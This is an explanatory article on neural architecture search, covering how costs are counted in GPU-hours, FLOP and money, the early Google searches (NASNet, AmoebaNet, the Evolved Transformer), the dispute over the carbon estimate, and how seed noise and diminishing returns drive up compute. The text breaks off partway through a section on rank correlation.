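# Automated Design of Neural Network Architectures and Its Cost Compared with Human Research

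## What is generative design of neural networks, and how is its cost counted?

In generative design, a person states goals and limits, and a program produces many candidate designs, tests them and keeps the best. Mechanical engineers use it for brackets, frames and mounts. Machine-learning researchers use it for neural networks, which are programs that learn a task by adjusting millions or billions of numbers to fit examples. They call it neural architecture search (NAS), or just architecture search. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the late 1980s. It drew little attention until around 2017, when Google researchers published a search based on reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. In many systems of 2026, a language model proposes the designs by writing the code for a new network, then runs the experiment and reads the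 result before trying again.

### From a bracket to a network

*Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022), by an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes the design of a bracket to hold a 1.35 kg mirror assembly in a balloon-borne telescope. The bracket had to fit two bolt patterns, keep out of the light path, survive a shock of 10 g vertically and 3 g sideways, have no natural vibration below 100 hertz, and weigh about 0.2 kg. One engineer spent roughly 30 minutes entering these requirements. The software then filled the permitted volume with small cubes, simulated the stresses, deleted cubes that carried little load, checked what remained against the requirements, and repeated the process. After about an hour it had a 0.2 kg design that a machine shop could make, with a lowest predicted natural vibration of 147 hertz.

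Two expert engineers spent two days on the same problem. McClelland's 2023 slides, also titled *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, report four human iterations and 31 by the software. The first human design weighed 0.59 kg, the next two vibrated at 37 and 65 hertz, and the fourth met the requirements but could not be manufactured. The tenfold saving may not carry over to other parts, because it comes from one bracket and was reported by the person who developed the process. McClelland also told NASA that the algorithms still "need a human eye" because they sometimes make structures too thin.

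The process was fast because designs were tested in simulation, without cutting metal. Each iteration took about two minutes of computing. The simulation also predicted vibration well. When McClelland's team shook three finished brackets, the brackets' lowest frequencies were within 3 percent of the prediction.

When the design is a neural network instead of a bracket, the goal is accuracy on some task, and the limits are memory, speed or size. *State of Compact Architecture Search For Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one such method, *Generative Synthesis*, in which a generator produces networks that must satisfy limits and performance targets set by a human. Networks have no equivalent of the stress simulation, because no known formula reliably predicts a network's accuracy from its blueprint. The program therefore has to train the network, or a version that takes less computation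 to train, and measure its accuracy.

Short training runs can rank designs incorrectly. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) trained 20 designs twice, once for five minutes and once for two hours, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A five-minute test with that correlation can pick out a large improvement, but it will often put two similar designs in the wrong order.

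### What the program changes

A neural network's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Its *architecture* consists of the layers, the operations in each layer and the connections between them. *Hyperparameters* are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into one update). The *training recipe* is the whole training procedure, including the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), its hyperparameters, the treatment of the data and the length of training.

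Neural architecture search overlaps with hyperparameter optimization. Li and Talwalkar (2018), in *What is neural architecture search?*, regard the number of layers as a hyperparameter and call the usual division between the two fields a "false dichotomy". White and colleagues accept the overlap but defend treating architecture search as a separate field. An engineer can usually change the learning rate without affecting which batch sizes are possible, whereas an architecture is a graph in which one choice affects which others are possible, and methods built for graphs tend to search it better.

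Recent systems often change several of these things at once. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a single proposal can combine any number of changes to architecture, optimisation and training objective, while model size, data and training budget stay fixed. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) uses "recipe" to cover architecture as well as data, losses and compression.

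That freedom makes results harder to interpret, because a gain that seems to come from a better architecture may come from a better learning rate. Wijaya tested for this by comparing a language-model agent that had full freedom with one instructed not to change the architecture. On English text, architecture changes accounted for 81 percent of the improvement. On SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, the restricted agent beat the free one. The models were tiny (about 8.6 million weights) and each condition had only three to five runs, so the exact shares are not very reliable, and the reversal between the two kinds of data is more informative.

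Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) made a similar check on image and other tasks in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*. They kept the first architecture that a language model proposed and let the model tune only the recipe for 160 trials. On one image task, this reduced the test error from about 70 to 57 percent. When the model could also change the architecture, the error fell to 11 percent after 160 trials.

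### The three parts of a search and its objective

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, sort search methods by three components, and most of the field has adopted their scheme.

The *search space* is the set of architectures the program can propose. For the bracket, it was every shape that fits between the bolts and stays outside the light path. Search spaces for networks vary enormously in size. White and colleagues give 423,624 architectures for one popular research benchmark and about 10^35 for NASNet, an influential space for image networks. A small space full of choices known to work is easy to search but unlikely to contain anything new. People usually build search spaces around successful human designs, which is why Li and Talwalkar deny that the methods are fully automated.

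The *search strategy* picks the next candidate. It can sample at random, mutate the best designs so far, follow a learned policy, or use a language model that is given the earlier results. Any strategy has to split the search between refining designs that already work and trying different ones.

*Performance estimation* scores each candidate architecture. Training the candidate fully gives the most accurate score. A proxy evaluation reduces the compute needed by using a smaller model, less data or fewer training steps.

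White and colleagues point out that this scheme does not fit weight-sharing methods, which are a large family. In these methods, the program trains one big network that contains all the candidates, and it chooses among them in the same process that estimates how good they are.

Mathematically, architecture search is a problem with one optimisation nested inside another, which *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) calls "bi-level". In the notation of White and colleagues, with $A$ for the search space:

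$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a)$$

Here $L$ is a loss, a measure of error. The right-hand side is ordinary training, which finds the weights $w^*(a)$ that minimise the loss on the training data for a given architecture $a$. The left-hand side compares architectures, each with its own trained weights, by their loss on separate validation data. The validation data is separate because a network can memorise its training examples, so ranking architectures by training loss would tend to favour those that memorise.

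The formula also shows why the search takes so much computation. To compute the left-hand side for even one architecture, the program must first solve the right-hand side, which requires a training run. Real searches never solve it exactly; they stop training at some point and use an approximate, noisy $w^*(a)$.

The best of many validation scores also tends to overstate how good the chosen network is, because some of its lead will be luck. Researchers therefore hold back a third set of data, the test set, and use it only after choosing a network. In one task studied by Jeong and colleagues, the search cut the validation error in short training runs from about 10 to 6 percent, but the chosen network, fully trained, had a test error of 0.85 percent, compared with 0.32 percent for the first network proposed.

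### Counting the cost

One identity covers nearly every search:

**total cost = (number of candidates × cost per evaluation) + cost of proposing + cost of final validation**

Proposing designs costs almost nothing when a program draws them at random, and noticeably more when a large language model writes each one. Final validation means training a shortlist of designs properly, usually with several random starts. It should also include the second round of hyperparameter tuning that Li and Talwalkar describe, which tunes the architecture the search found.

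In an invented example, a language model proposes 200 candidate networks at 10 cents each, or 20 dollars in all. The search trains each candidate for half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), which takes 100 GPU-hours. The five best then get full training at 12 GPU-hours each, another 60 GPU-hours. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the total cost is 20 + 200 + 120 = 340 dollars. Fully training all 200 candidates would have taken 2,400 GPU-hours and cost 4,820 dollars with the proposals, about 14 times as much. The saving is real only if the good designs score well enough after half an hour of training to reach the final five.

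Published searches follow the same pattern. Jeong and colleagues allow up to 160 candidates in each of two search phases, train each candidate for 30 percent of its planned length with a cap of one GPU-hour, and fully train the best eight from each phase. The search therefore uses at most 320 GPU-hours on partial training, plus up to 16 full training runs. Wijaya's study comprised 3,106 five-minute runs, or about 259 GPU-hours of training. Weight sharing fits the pattern less well because its computation goes mainly into the one big network, and Jeong and colleagues compare such methods by hours rather than by number of evaluations.

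Hours are only one of the possible units, and each has its own blind spot.

A *GPU-hour* is one graphics processor running for one hour, and a *GPU-day* is 24 of those. Both are easy to record, but a new data-centre chip does far more computation in an hour than an old gaming card. Wijaya had to shrink a 50.3-million-parameter model, designed for Nvidia's H100, to 8.6 million parameters so that a weaker A10G could complete enough training in five minutes.

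A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so a count of FLOP does not depend on the hardware. For the transformer networks behind language models there is a handy rule:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token the network processes, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Computing how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six per parameter for each token. A model with 50 million parameters that trains on a billion tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOP), or 50 minutes on a processor that sustains 10^14 FLOP per second. This rule undercounts when texts are very long, and it fails for convolutional image networks, which apply the same parameter at many positions. A network with a low count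 can still run slowly, because some designs leave much of the chip idle.

*Wall-clock time* is the time from start to finish, so methods that can run many trials in parallel do better on this measure. *Money* covers everything with a price, including the language model's fees and people's wages, but the total changes whenever rental rates change.

Which of two methods costs less can depend on which of these units is used. Suppose that random sampling makes 1,000 five-minute runs on 100 older processors. Each processor rents for 1 dollar an hour and sustains 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second. A language-model agent makes 100 five-minute runs, one after another, on a single newer processor that rents for 3 dollars an hour and sustains 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Each of the agent's proposals costs 30 cents.

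| Unit | Random sampling | Language-model agent | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 83 | 8.3 | Agent |
| FLOP | 6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^18 | Random sampling |
| Wall-clock time | 50 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | Random sampling |
| Money | 83 dollars | 55 dollars | Agent |

If each proposal cost 1 dollar, the agent's bill would rise to 125 dollars and the result in the last row would reverse. These numbers are invented, but they follow a real pattern of work. Wijaya's agent did about 100 experiments per run, one after another, because each proposal depended on the results so far. Extra processors could not have shortened that sequence.

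The choice of unit can also leave out part of the cost. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) gives nine methods the same 24 hours of GPU training time and plots their progress against time spent training. This is a fair way to compare how well the methods use their experiments, but it leaves out the cost of running the language models that write the proposals.

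### Human research as a search

A researcher designing a network by hand follows the same loop of proposing, measuring and revising. The search space is anything the researcher can code, the search strategy is judgement informed by the literature, and the performance estimate usually comes from a small training run. Elsken and colleagues call the manual process "time-consuming and error-prone". But it needs few experiments, because a good researcher rejects most bad ideas without training anything.

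When a human researcher proposes the candidates, the number of candidates in the cost identity is small and the cost of proposing them is large. For example, a researcher who costs an employer 100 dollars an hour might work for two weeks, or 80 hours, and run 20 experiments of 10 GPU-hours each. The salary comes to 8,000 dollars and the computing, at 2 dollars per GPU-hour, to 400. Halving the number of experiments would save only 200 dollars, while an automated search with free proposals could use 4,200 GPU-hours before it cost as much as the researcher's project. For the largest language models, computing can cost more than salaries, since one experiment may occupy thousands of processors for days.

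The costs counted for human research and for automated search both leave out the decades of earlier work, including failed experiments, that taught the researcher which ideas to skip. An automated search relies on much of the same knowledge, through a search space modelled on human designs or a language model trained on published papers. Counting every failed candidate in the search but not the work behind the researcher's judgement would bias the comparison towards the human, while ignoring the work of building the search space by hand would bias it towards the machine.

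## How did the first architecture searches work, and what did they cost?

Between 2016 and 2019, Google researchers published four architecture searches that shaped the field and gave it a reputation for requiring enormous amounts of computation. Nearly all of the computation went into evaluating candidate networks, because each search trained between 12,800 and 20,000 of them. Two searches used reinforcement learning to choose candidates, and two used evolution.

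### A network that writes networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the *controller*, to write descriptions of other networks. The controller is a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and uses each item as input for the next. They tested the method mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The search repeats four steps.

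1. The controller writes an architecture as a string of tokens. For a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, it picks a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, then a width from the same list, then the number of filters. For each choice it computes a probability for every option and draws one at random. It also chooses which earlier layers feed into each layer.
2. A program builds this *child network* and trains it on 45,000 images for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.
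3. The program measures the child's accuracy on 5,000 validation images. The reward is the best accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing stretches the differences near the top, so that accuracies of 90 and 93 percent become rewards of 0.73 and 0.80.
4. The program adjusts the controller's weights so that the choices behind good networks become more probable.

The last step needs a special rule. A filter can be 3 or 5 pixels wide but not 3.1, so the program can't compute how a tiny change in the design would change the accuracy. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the controller's probabilities and the rewards:

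$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{(t-1):1};\theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

$\theta$ stands for the controller's weights and $J$ for its expected reward. The controller has generated $m$ architectures of $T$ tokens each, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $P$ is the probability the controller gave that token given the tokens before it. $R_k$ is the reward of child $k$, and $b$ is a baseline, a running average of earlier accuracies. The gradient of $\log P$ is the direction to move the weights to make a token more likely. Multiplying it by $R_k - b$ makes the tokens of better-than-average networks more likely and those of worse networks less likely. Without the baseline, the gradient estimate would still be right on average but much noisier, because every reward is positive and even a poor network would reinforce its own tokens.

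A hundred copies of the controller each trained eight child networks at a time, so 800 networks trained at once on 800 GPUs. The CIFAR-10 search trained 12,800 child networks in all.

The best network had a test error of 3.65 percent. In their abstract, Zoph and Le compare this with 3.74 percent for DenseNet, a human design with a similar pattern of connections. But their results also include a newer DenseNet with an error of 3.46 percent and about two-thirds as many parameters. They don't consider that comparison exact, because the newer DenseNet used a parameter-saving kind of layer that they had not used. Still, the search came close to the best human design of the time without passing it. People also contributed to the 3.65 percent result by choosing where to put two pooling layers (which shrink the image), tuning the best network's learning rate and other settings, and adding 40 filters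 to every layer. The extra filters cut the error from 4.47 to 3.65 percent.

The search did better on language. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at every word. The best resulting model reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is roughly the number of words among which a model's prediction is split, so lower is better. The new model had more than twice as many parameters as the earlier one, but a version of about equal size still reached 64.0.

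### GPU-hours or GPU-days?

Zoph and Le give the number of GPUs but no running time. The usual figure of 28 days comes from a footnote in their next paper, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, which puts the earlier search at 800 GPUs for 28 days, "resulting in 22,400 GPU-hours". The multiplication gives a different unit:

**800 GPUs × 28 days = 22,400 GPU-days = 537,600 GPU-hours**

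Repeating the printed unit understates the cost by a factor of 24. The same footnote says the newer search used 500 GPUs for 4 days, or 2,000 "GPU-hours", which should be 2,000 GPU-days. That search trained 20,000 networks, so 2,000 GPU-hours would have allowed only six minutes for each. The corrected total allows 2.4 hours, close to the figure of about two hours that *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) gives for training a candidate on CIFAR-10.

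The 28-day figure is uncertain. White and colleagues give two weeks, which would halve the total to 11,200 GPU-days. The longer figure is better supported, because Zoph and Le, who ran the original experiment, co-wrote the paper that reports it. But 22,400 GPU-days across 12,800 child networks is 42 GPU-hours each, which seems long for small image networks, so the total may cover more than one of their searches.

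### NASNet and the repeated cell

Human designers of image networks often build a small module and repeat it many times. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues restricted their search space to networks built this way. They fixed the outline of the network by hand, as a stack of *cells*, and left the controller to design only the cells. It designed a normal cell, which keeps the image the same size, and a reduction cell, which halves the image's height and width. All copies of a cell have the same structure, but each learns its own weights.

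Each cell has five blocks, and the controller makes five choices for each block. It picks two inputs, an operation to apply to each input (from a list of 13 common ones, such as a 3×3 convolution), and a way to combine the two results. The two cells take 50 choices in total, however deep the final network is.

Because the description doesn't depend on depth, the team could search on small networks and build large ones. They trained each candidate, which had only a few cells, for just 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. They then stacked more and wider copies of the best cells and trained the resulting network from scratch on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million larger images in 1,000 classes.

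The main text gives 500 GPUs for this search and the appendix gives 450. With 450 GPUs, the four-day search took 1,800 GPU-days, the figure that *SNAS* (2018), a paper on a later search method, lists for NASNet. Zoph and colleagues call the new search about seven times more efficient than the old one, which is 28 days divided by 4. GPU-days fell about elevenfold, but the newer search ran on faster chips (Nvidia's P100 instead of the K40), so the amount of computation fell by less. After the search, the team trained the 250 best candidates to convergence to find the winner.

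The largest NASNet classified 82.7 percent of ImageNet images correctly at the first guess, 1.2 points better than the best published human design. It matched the accuracy of SENet, a human design that was then unpublished, with a little over half the computation (23.8 billion multiply-add operations per image, against 42.3 billion). Among networks small enough for phones, a smaller NASNet reached 74.0 percent, against 70.9 percent for the human-designed ShuffleNet, with a similar amount of computation.

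### Evolution in place of the controller

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept the NASNet search space and replaced the controller with an evolutionary algorithm, which is simple enough to state in full:

1. Generate 100 random architectures, train each one and record its validation accuracy. These are the population.
2. Draw 25 members of the population at random and take the most accurate as the parent. This is the tournament.
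3. Copy the parent's architecture and usually make one random change, a mutation: reconnect one input inside a cell, or swap one operation for another.
4. Train this child, record its accuracy and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest member of the population, however accurate it is.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the search has trained 20,000 networks, then return the most accurate of them all.

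The new idea was to remove the oldest member of the population, rather than the worst member of a random sample as is usual. Real and colleagues conjecture that this helps because training is noisy, so a mediocre architecture will sometimes score well by luck. Under the usual rule, it can then stay in the population for the whole search and produce many children. The age rule eventually removes it, and its architecture survives only through children that score well when trained from scratch. They tested this explanation on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise, and the age rule did better there too.

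They also ran the first controlled comparison of search methods for image networks. Evolution, reinforcement learning and random sampling each had five runs of 20,000 candidates, with the same search space and training code. Evolution found accurate networks sooner, taking roughly half as long as reinforcement learning to get halfway to the final accuracy. By the end, the two had reached similar accuracy, and both did better than random sampling. When the researchers enlarged the best networks and trained them fully, the evolved ones were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning and took less computation to run.

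The comparison looks fair to reinforcement learning. Real and colleagues started it from settings that the NASNet team had already tuned and tried eight more learning rates, while for evolution they tried five combinations of population and tournament size. The full-scale comparison covers only CIFAR-10 and one search space, although smaller tests on other datasets and search spaces gave similar results. Later experiments examined how much of the winning networks' performance came from the search and how much from a well-designed search space.

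Each run used 450 K40 GPUs for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. The fifteen runs therefore took about 47,000 GPU-days, more than twice as many as Zoph and Le's search, not counting the tuning runs.

The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet, practically the same as NASNet at about the same size. A version with more than five times as many parameters reached 83.9 percent, a record at the time, though much of that gain probably came from its size.

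### The Evolved Transformer

By 2019 the Transformer, a human design from 2017, had become the leading architecture for language tasks. David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le used evolution to look for a better one, judging candidates by how well they translated English to German. Evaluation was harder here because full training took ten hours on one TPU v2, a Google chip made for neural networks, and proxy evaluations on part of the data did not predict the full result well enough.

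Their first remedy was to start the population from the Transformer instead of from random designs. The search space held about 7 × 10^115 architectures. In trial searches, the runs seeded with the Transformer reached an average perplexity of 4.50, better than the unmodified Transformer's 4.75, while the runs that started from random designs averaged 5.23. On that budget, the program could improve on the human design but did not match it from scratch.

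The other remedy was a system of hurdles that gave more training to better candidates. Every candidate trained for 60,000 steps. After 5,000 candidates, the average score of the population became a hurdle, and later candidates that cleared it trained for another 60,000 steps. After 5,000 more candidates, a second hurdle was added, and those that cleared it trained for another 120,000 steps. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates did not get past the first hurdle. The search used 979 million training steps, compared with the 3.6 billion needed to train every candidate for the full 240,000. In the trials, the hurdles made the results more consistent, but the average was only slightly better than that of the best search without them (4.50 against 4.53).

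The Evolved Transformer raised the record BLEU score on the translation test from 29.7 to 29.8. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The search had found a more efficient design than the Transformer, but its advantage shrank as the models grew, from 0.7 points at 7 million parameters to 0.2 at more than 200 million.

| Search | Candidates | Processors and time | Processor-days | Hours per candidate |
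|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 800 K40 GPUs, 28 days | 22,400 | 42 |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 P100 GPUs, 4 days | 2,000 | 2.4 |
| AmoebaNet (one run) | 20,000 | 450 K40 GPUs, 7 days | 3,150 | 3.8 |
| Evolved Transformer | 15,000 | 200 TPU v2 chips, 6.8 days | 1,360 | 2.2 |

The chips differ in speed, so the last two columns give only a rough comparison. For the Evolved Transformer, the 200 chips and 6.8 days come from a later Google recalculation. The original paper mentions 270 workers with one chip each, which would shorten the search without changing the processor-days.

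### The dispute over its carbon cost

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* that the Evolved Transformer search would emit 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. That is about five times what an average car emits in its lifetime, including fuel.

They started from the search's 979 million training steps. The 2017 Transformer paper reported that the "big" model took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs. At that rate, the search would occupy eight GPUs for 274,120 hours. They multiplied those hours by the power draw, by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and by the average carbon intensity of American electricity.

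Two years later Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Five assumptions separate the two estimates:

| Assumption | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues | Estimate falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | "Big" Transformer | Smaller "base" Transformer | 2.3 times |
| Chips per candidate | 8 | 1 | 8 times |
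| Type of chip | P100 GPU | TPU v2 | 3.3 times |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times |
| Carbon intensity of electricity | US average | Google's Georgia site | Almost no change |

Strubell and colleagues' estimate assumed the wrong model size and number of chips for the search. Correcting both errors lowers the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 15.2 tonnes. The remaining factor of about five comes from a difference in scenario. Strubell and colleagues modelled ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, while Patterson and colleagues described Google's own equipment.

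The three people who wrote "The Evolved Transformer" also signed the correction, so they had inside knowledge and an interest in a low number. But the largest part of the correction doesn't depend on trusting them, because the original paper states that each worker had a single chip. They also concede that the details were scattered through that paper and easy to miss.

Strubell and colleagues' own results gave reason to doubt their GPU estimate. They listed the same search at 32,623 hours on a TPU, while the GPU estimate amounts to 2.2 million GPU-hours. That would make one TPU 67 times as fast as one P100, but Patterson and colleagues measured a ratio of four or five. Strubell and colleagues could not calculate emissions for the TPU because its power draw was not public, but they estimated its cost at 44,000 to 147,000 dollars, compared with 0.9 to 3.2 million for the GPUs. Their text used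 the TPU cost, so their discussion of money was much more accurate than the carbon figure.

Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271 watts for a P100 system, but they based their corrected figure of 15.2 tonnes on the earlier estimate of 189 watts. Using their own measurement gives about 22 tonnes, which makes the original figure 13 times too high for an average data centre instead of 18.7 times.

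Both estimates also cover only the final search. Before it, So and colleagues ran the trial searches that tested seeding and hurdles, running each set-up three times. These trials total about 6.6 billion steps, nearly seven times the main search, excluding those with a random start, whose exact length is not given. At Google's rate of emissions, they add about 22 tonnes, bringing the total to about 25. Whether to include them depends on whether the estimate is meant to cover a single search or the research project that made the search work.

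Many readers also took the figure for the emissions from training one model, an easy mistake because Strubell and colleagues had listed it under the heading "Training one model". *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of emissions from machine learning, still gave the 284 tonnes, and the comparison with five cars, as the emissions from training and fine-tuning a large Transformer with architecture search.

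A search happens once, and any number of people can then use the architecture. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the Evolved Transformer saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions in the training of Meena, a Google chatbot, or 15 times the emissions of the search. Their estimate assumes a saving of about a third, but the measured energy saving on translation was 25 percent. At 25 percent, the saving for Meena would have been about 32 tonnes, ten times the emissions of the final search but only slightly more than those of the final search and the trials together.

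Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, go further and argue that a search saves more energy than it uses once people have trained the resulting model more than a few times. That holds for large models such as Meena, which took 232 megawatt-hours to train. The search took 7.5, so training Meena once was enough to recover that energy. But for the translation model that So and colleagues were trying to improve, the new design saved about 10 kilowatt-hours per training run on Google's chips, so recovering the energy used in the search would take roughly 750 runs.

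## Why does the search use so much compute and time?

A search has to train many candidate networks, and each score is only a rough guide to how good the design is. Because the scores are unreliable, the search has to train even more candidates or train the same one again.

### How many designs there are

*Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) describes NAS-Bench-201, a research benchmark with a small search space. Its cell has four nodes, and an edge joins each pair of nodes. Each of the six edges carries one of five operations, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 designs.

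The NASNet space is far larger. The first of a cell's five blocks chooses each of its two inputs from two options, the second from three (it can also use the first block's output), and so on up to six. With 13 operations for each input and two ways to combine the results, the count is:

**descriptions of one cell = (2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)² × 13^10 × 2^5 ≈ 2.3 × 10^18**

A network has two kinds of cell, so the total number of descriptions is the square of this number, about 5 × 10^36. Some of them describe the same network, since swapping a block's two inputs along with their operations doesn't change the block. White and colleagues give the number of architectures as 10^35.

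Nobody can train every design in a large search space. Wen, Liu and colleagues report in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* that a design in NAS-Bench-101 takes an average of 32 minutes to train, so training all 423,624 would take roughly 25 years on one TPU. At that speed, training every design in the NASNet space would take about 6 × 10^30 years.

But a large search space doesn't by itself make a search use a lot of compute. The best of *k* randomly sampled designs will on average be in about the top 100/*k* percent, whatever the size of the space. With a hundred samples, that is the top 1 percent, whether there are 15,625 designs or 10^35. The compute needed depends on how much better the top 0.01 percent of designs are than the top 1 percent.

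### Diminishing returns

Suppose that the quality of randomly chosen designs follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the best of $N$ draws will lie above the average, measured in standard deviations:

$$E(N) \approx (0.2069 \,\ln \ln N + 0.942)^4$$

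For $N = 100$, $\ln \ln N$ is 1.527, the bracket is 1.258 and its fourth power is 2.50. The exact value, from a table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, is 2.508.

| Candidates | Lead of the best over the average | GPU-hours, at 2.4 per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 24 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 24,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2,400,000 |

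Testing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 takes 100 times as much compute and makes the best design's lead over the average about 1.5 times as large. If designs average 93 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of half a point (invented figures), the best of the first 100 leads by 1.25 points after 240 GPU-hours. Testing the other 9,900 takes another 23,760 GPU-hours and adds 0.68 points. Doubling the lead of the best of 100 would take about two million candidates.

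Wen and colleagues saw the same flattening on NAS-Bench-101, where 5,000 random designs gave only a small gain over 2,000. The formula predicts that 2.5 times the compute gives a 7 percent larger lead.

Real scores are not exactly normal. Accuracy has a ceiling, so the gains from further sampling shrink faster, while in a space with a few outstanding designs, longer sampling would help more. The formula also assumes independent draws, so it only partly applies to evolution and reinforcement learning, which use earlier results to raise the average quality of the designs they propose.

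### Seed noise

Two training runs of the same recipe end with different scores if they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this variation on a language model with 300 million parameters and found that the loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008 over five runs. Changing only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072, so holding one of them fixed hardly reduces the variation.

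How much of the winner's lead is luck depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and $e$ the standard deviation of the noise. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a rule known as the breeder's equation:

$$\text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \text{measured lead}$$

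Noise spreads the measured scores out more than the true qualities, giving them a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$. If the noise is as large as the real differences ($e = s$), the best of 100 candidates will have a measured lead of 2.50 × 1.41 = 3.54 $s$, but its true lead is half of that, 1.77 $s$. Without noise, 16 candidates would have been enough to get the same true lead, so the other 84 training runs only make up for the noise.

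Hu and Tang checked the rule on language models that rewrite their own instructions. This task differs from architecture design but uses the same kind of selection. The rule's predictions of the ratio of true to measured lead were off by 0.064 on average. When the models chose among rewrites using only 16 test questions, the winner's true lead was between 1 and 51 percent of the measured lead.

Even a search that trained every design could miss the best one. Wen and colleagues simulated a search that picks the design with the highest validation score out of all 423,624 in NAS-Bench-101. Its choice had an average test accuracy of 94.18 percent, compared with 94.32 percent for the best design. Some of that gap comes from seed noise and some from differences between the validation and test images. The 94.32 figure is also slightly inflated, because it is the highest of 423,624 noisy test results.

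The obvious remedy is to train each recipe several times and compare averages. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed per recipe:

$$n = 2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the seed noise and $\delta$ is the true difference between the recipes. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.645 allows a 5 percent chance of accepting a change that does nothing, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. If the recipes differ by half a standard deviation, $n$ = 2 × 6.18 × 4 = 49.5, so each recipe needs 50 runs.

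The formula assumes independent runs and normally distributed noise whose size is known and equal for both recipes. It also assumes that the researcher tests only whether the new recipe is better; testing for a difference in either direction raises the number to 63. Larger differences take far fewer runs to confirm, with 13 runs of each recipe for a difference of one standard deviation and four for a difference of two.

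For the 300-million-parameter model, half a standard deviation is a difference of 0.004 in loss. If one run took 12 GPU-hours, confirming a gain of that size would take 1,200 GPU-hours. Repeated runs are uncommon for large models, according to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which cites two comparisons, of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, that trained each method once. With one run of each method, the gap has to exceed 2.3 standard deviations to pass the same 5 percent test. The size of the noise is often unknown as well, because measuring it on large models takes too much compute, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out.

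The same problem occurs with small models, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that rerunning one configuration there changes the loss by more than most edits do, which misleads language-model agents. Some systems, such as *AutoScientists* (2026), check small improvements by rerunning them with a second seed.

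Noise can change which search method is best. Local search trains every design one change away from the current best, then moves to whichever performs best. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), it beat every other method on two benchmarks when noise was minimal. With ordinary noise, it did only about as well as Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next candidate.

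### Cheap tests that rank designs wrongly

The usual measure of how well a proxy evaluation ranks designs is Spearman's rank correlation. For $K$ designs it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

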